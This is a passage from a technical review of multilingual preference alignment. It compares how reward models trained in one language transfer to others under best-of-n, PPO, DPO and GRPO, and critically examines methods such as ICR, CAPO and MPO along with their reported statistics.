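The researchers also asked native or advanced speakers to compare summaries in English and Spanish. English summaries from the PPO-tuned model won 61.4% of comparisons against the untuned model's when the reward model was English, and 66.2% when it was Vietnamese. In eight of the ten combinations, a reward model from another language did better than the local one. But each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 6 points, and all five foreign reward models in each language are compared with the same local one. The human results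 support the claim that a foreign reward model can be about as good as a local one, but not that it is better.

In a second task, open-ended dialogue, the human results were less favourable to the English reward model. In Spanish, best-of-n won 52.0% of human comparisons with the English reward model and 56.4% with the Spanish one. With 100 human comparisons per combination, this difference could easily be chance. Both language-model judges put the English reward model slightly ahead in the same task.

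The researchers suggest that a reward model may work well in a language it wasn't trained on because the language model can't exploit its quirks in that language. For example, if a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, only a model that writes in Spanish can learn to use them. To test this, the researchers tried to predict the reward scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variance when a reward model scored text in its training language and 63% when it scored text in another, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

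### Best-of-n and PPO favour different reward models

The best reward model depended on the method. The table shows win rates from *Reuse Your Rewards*, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over the six languages of the summaries.

| Language of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| German | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Russian | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| Spanish | 59.1% | 58.1% |
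| Turkish | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| Vietnamese | 55.6% | 61.0% |

The Vietnamese reward model comes last with best-of-n and first with PPO. Each average covers thousands of comparisons, so sampling error in the evaluation can't explain the reversal, although results can vary a good deal between PPO runs. The English reward model's advantage over the local ones also disappears with PPO, ranging from −0.5 to +0.9 points in the five other languages.

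PPO responds to the distances between scores as well as their order, so a reward model with mediocre rankings but well-spread scores could still be effective for training, as Razin and colleagues later showed in English. The Vietnamese reward model may be an example. It might also reward some feature that PPO can amplify and GPT-4 rates highly. An offset probably doesn't explain the result, because each PPO run involved a single language and the baseline network had only one offset to learn. A larger scale would mean more drift from the untuned model, but the researchers found no clear relation between drift and win rate.

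They also found that a reward model's accuracy hardly predicted how useful it was. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the two was only 0.1 for either method, so the more accurate of two reward models was also the more useful one about 55% of the time. For summaries, accuracy here means the share that the reward model places on the correct side of a cut-off between good and bad. An offset lowers this kind of accuracy without changing which of 64 summaries scores highest. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence against the claim, which relies on accurate rankings, because best-of-n and labelled DPO need pairwise accuracy within a prompt.

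### English labels for DPO

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* tested DPO itself. The researchers collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. For tuning, they translated 10,000 prompts into each of the four languages and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to every prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Both answers were to the same translated prompt, so any constant offset in the scores for that language cancelled.

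Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo in every language, with the largest gain, 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. They did better than labels from the target-language reward model in three languages and equally well in Chinese. The results are averages over five runs, with GPT-4o as the judge. The study's introduction gives an average increase of 9.5%, which can't be in percentage points if the largest single increase was 9.3.

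The tuned models improved even though choosing the best and worst of four answers is a harder test of the ranking than CROCO. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of four answers are on average about 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with about 4.3 under CROCO's selection rule. For a reward model whose errors vary as much as true quality does, about 90% of labels would be correct with four answers, compared with over 99% in CROCO.

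The tie after tuning in Chinese is the most informative result, because the English and Chinese reward models had scored differently on a translated version of RewardBench. On Chinese chat pairs, the English reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B ranked only 54.7% correctly, 14 points fewer than its Chinese counterpart. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base, the gap was 11 points. The English models had higher overall averages only because they scored 17 to 27 points better on reasoning pairs. The tie suggests that neither the chat score nor the overall average reliably indicates how well a reward model labels a particular model's answers.

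The "target-language" reward models here were trained on translations of English preference pairs, not on preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers. The comparison shows that translating English preference data before training brought no benefit. *Reuse Your Rewards* reports a similar result with best-of-n, where reward models trained on translated ratings had an average win rate of 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% for those trained on untranslated ratings. Neither result measures how useful 86,000 original Korean preferences would be.

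The researchers think English training works because it disturbs the base model's multilingual abilities least. They measured how similar a reward model's internal representations of the same text were across five languages. Training on English kept the representations closest to the base model's, while training on Korean made them most similar across languages. But the advantage of English depends on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter base, the English reward model's average accuracy was between 0.9 points lower and 1.1 points higher than the target-language models'. The choice of training language may therefore matter little with larger models.

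### Rewards taken from the language model itself

Instead of an external reward model, a developer can also use the implicit reward of a model already tuned with DPO in English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (ICR) does this with a version of Llama-3-8B. The researchers translated 3,000 prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, sampled ten answers per prompt in each language, and paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. They then tuned the model with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, and repeated the process once.

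The method is called cross-lingual because the reward combines an English instruction with an answer in another language:

$$R_c = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here x_en is the English version of the prompt with an added request to reply in the target language, and α|y| is a length penalty. Despite its name, ICR compares answers only within a language. For example, it compares a Spanish answer only with the nine other answers to the same Spanish prompt.

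The study compares this reward with two alternatives. The "multilingual" reward uses the translated instruction instead of the English one. The "translate-to-English" reward keeps the English instruction and translates the answer into English before scoring it. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs on which the reward agreed with GPT-4o, averaged over the four non-English languages. The last column gives the change in length-corrected win rate in those languages after one round of tuning.

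| Implicit reward | Accuracy | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction, original answer | 65% | +3.2 to +5.5 points |
| Translated instruction, original answer | 56% | About 0 to +4.1 points |
| English instruction, translated answer | 47% | Lower in all four languages |

This experiment comes closer than any other with these methods to changing only the quality of the ranking, because the starting model, the prompts and the training method stayed the same. In the earlier formula for random label errors, label accuracies of 65%, 56% and 47% correspond to initial pushes of about 30%, 12% and −6% of full strength, and the effects of tuning fall in the same order. The experiment also shows that the ranking within a language can change when only the language of the instruction changes, which an offset could not cause.

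The accuracy test used only 100 pairs per language, all drawn from those the first reward had selected. The two responses in each pair score far apart on that reward's scale, which favours it if the other rewards had to rank the same pairs. GPT-4o supplied the accuracy verdicts and the closely related GPT-4 judged the tuned models, so biases they share could strengthen the measured link between accuracy and outcome.

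The same test included a reward model trained on real multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena. This model agreed with GPT-4o on 62% of the non-English pairs, compared with 65% for the researchers' English-derived reward. With 400 pairs, the difference is within the margin of error, though the researchers count it as a win for their reward. They did not tune a model with the Chatbot Arena reward, so the test does not compare tuning results.

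Two rounds of ICR raised the average length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, including English, from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run on languages further from English, win rates rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai. These figures are not corrected for length, which matters because tuning made the model's answers longer in the main experiment. In that experiment, removing the length penalty from the reward lowered the first round's length-corrected win rate from 16.5% to 14.3%. Correcting the preference for long answers helped because that error differs between answers, whereas correcting an offset common to all answers would have changed nothing.

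Language-imbalance rewarding, an earlier method from the same research group, uses no score. It assumes that a model answers better in its dominant language, so for a Spanish prompt, it prefers an answer the model wrote in English and then translated into Spanish over one it wrote directly in Spanish. The two answers in a pair are again in the same language, but the label depends on an assumption about quality across languages. When the ICR researchers ran this method on their own starting model, the average length-corrected win rate rose to 13.9%, compared with 16.5% after one round of ICR. They attribute the difference to the coarse signal, since the label doesn't depend on what the two answers contain. Preferring translated text could also teach the model to write text that reads like a translation.

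MAPO, a method for multilingual reasoning, compares content across languages. According to the ICR researchers, it uses an external translation model to measure how consistent an answer in a weaker language is with one in the dominant language. The scores could easily be higher for Spanish than for Thai, but this difference cancels as long as the competing answers are all in Thai and share the same English reference. An incorrect English reference is a more serious problem, because Thai answers that repeat the mistake would then score higher.

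### Does the size of the gap add anything?

All these methods turn scores into labels and discard the distances between them. Two methods from 2025 use the size of the gap between responses and reportedly outperform DPO, which might suggest that order alone is not enough. Both calculate the gap from the language model's own probabilities, not from an external reward model.

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that DPO ignores how decisively one answer beats another. Write u for the log-probability of the chosen answer and v for that of the rejected one. Their loss is

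$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(u - v) + \alpha\,\frac{u}{v}\right)$$

with β = 0.1 and α = 2. They call u/v the relative reward margin and intend it to be large when the model clearly prefers the chosen answer.

As printed, the ratio does the opposite. Log-probabilities are negative, so if u is −50 and v is −100, the chosen answer is far more likely but the ratio is only 0.5. Swapping the values raises it to 2. The effect on training follows from the derivative of the expression in brackets with respect to u:

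$$\beta + \frac{\alpha}{v} = \beta - \frac{\alpha}{|v|}$$

When v is −200, the push towards the chosen answer is 90% as strong as it would be without the extra term. At −40 it is half as strong, and above −20 it reverses. If the code follows the printed formula, CAPO gives more weight to pairs with improbable rejected answers, which are often long or in languages that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. This weighting may help some languages, but it does not measure confidence.

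The formula also explains why CAPO's loss is lower than DPO's from the first step, which Pokharel and colleagues present as a sign of more effective training. When u and v are about equal, the ratio is about 1 and adds 2 to the expression in brackets, so the loss starts near 0.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO. Adding a constant of 2 would lower the starting loss by the same amount without teaching the model anything.

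One experiment compared CAPO with DPO by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs, each made of a machine translation and a human correction, with the correction as the chosen answer. On held-out pairs, CAPO gave the correction a higher probability than the machine translation 16% more often than DPO did. This measure favours CAPO, which trains those probabilities directly, whereas DPO trains their change relative to a reference model. In a test of general conversation in seven languages, CAPO averaged 7.40 out of 10 and DPO 7.09, with nearly half of the total difference coming from Chinese. Because CAPO also drops the reference model, these results do not establish that the size of a preference gap adds useful information. A fair control would be the same loss with α set to zero.

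Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence. Their method, MPO, trains the model so that its gap between a safe and an unsafe answer in a target language approaches the gap that the original model has for the same pair in English. In symbols, it minimises

$$\big(\beta\, g_{\text{target}} - g_{\text{English}}\big)^2$$

where g is the difference in average log-probability per token. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to the original ones. The training set had 100 pairs in each of seven languages. The table shows how often harmful prompts in MultiJail, a safety test, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six languages.

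| Training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| DPO | 14.7% |
| IPO | 19.1% |
| rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels | 33.3% |
| MPO | 6.0% |
| MPO with Arabic gaps as the target | 17.0% |
| MPO with Swahili gaps as the target | 44.5% |
| MPO without dividing by answer length | 45.1% |
| MPO with a KL penalty instead of the second term | 42.1% |

MPO did much better than DPO, but without the division by length, or with a KL penalty, it made the model less safe than it had been before training (last two rows). The difference between MPO and DPO therefore can't be due to gap sizes alone. It was also much smaller for another model, Gemma-2-9B, where 10.6% of attacks succeeded after DPO and 6.8% after MPO.

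In a more specific test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap for each pair with a fixed value of 1.58, the average gap in their training data, and safety improved only a little. Larger constants improved safety more but seriously damaged the model's general abilities. The 1.58 test used the same algorithm and average target as MPO, so MPO's extra benefit must come from how the English gap varies from pair to pair; knowing which answer was safer was not enough, at least in this set-up.

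One possible explanation is that noisy pairs should get less weight, but this doesn't fit MPO well if the noise comes from translation. The target gap depends only on the English text, so a garbled Swahili translation of a pair gets the same target as a good one. Zhao and colleagues varied translation quality by using three sizes of the NLLB translation model, and MPO did best with each. Random label errors are not a convincing explanation either, because rDPO, which is designed to handle them, did worse than ordinary DPO.

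The English gaps may instead show which pairs are clear-cut. If the original model hardly distinguishes two answers in English, the label may be doubtful or the difference slight, and MPO sets only a small target gap in Swahili. If the English gap is negative, MPO trains against the label. Doubtful labels and slight differences are both reasons to treat some pairs differently even with perfect translations, but the experiment can't show which of them lies behind a small gap. Dropping the pairs with small or negative English gaps and training on the rest with equal targets would show how much of the benefit comes from filtering alone.

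The targets for Swahili pairs come from scores of English text, so errors in how the model scores Swahili can't affect them. A developer could do the same with an external reward model by scoring the English version of each pair and using the score gap between the two answers for the translated pair. This would avoid the compressed scale of Swahili scores and many ranking errors, but it wouldn't work for answers that a model writes directly in Swahili, because they have no English version.

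*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) was an early multilingual study comparing DPO with reinforcement learning under one reward model. Pokharel and colleagues describe it as exploring DPO alongside RLOO, which subtracts an offset from scores but keeps the distances between them. This comparison seems a more direct way to test whether gap sizes help, but an advantage for RLOO could also come from training on new answers as the model changes, since ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

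### Changing the calibration on purpose

The cleanest experiment would be to shift or rescale one reward model's scores by a known amount in some languages, then tune a model with and without the change. No such experiment appears to have been published, nor one that measures the effect of normalising rewards separately for each language in GRPO.

One reason may be that some training setups leave no effect to measure. In labelled DPO with same-language pairs, adding an offset to a language's scores leaves the training data unchanged. In standard GRPO, normalisation by language only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO's own standardisation within each prompt cancels both changes. Recent multilingual work often uses methods that cancel such differences. *Mending the Holes* (2026), on translation into many languages, standardises rewards over the candidate translations of a single source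 text.

The closest thing to a test of pooled normalisation comes from tool use, where a model must call a program with arguments in the right language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models with PPO, which normalised advantages over a whole batch, and with GRPO, which normalised them within each prompt. The rewards and training budgets were the same. GRPO produced correct calls 66.9% of the time and used the right language in the arguments 81.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% and 72.6% for PPO.

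The researchers attribute the difference to normalisation, because GRPO directly compares several attempts at the same request. This fits the prediction that pooled statistics make training noisier, but the two algorithms also differ in how they estimate the baseline. Running PPO with normalisation inside each prompt would have isolated the effect of normalisation. The experiment did not vary score levels between languages, so it isn't evidence about offsets.

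Deliberately changing the scale of reward scores in one language could have a measurable effect in PPO, in GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and in DPO with mixed-language pairs. Razin and colleagues tested compressed scores in English, but nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with scores compressed in one language and unchanged in another.
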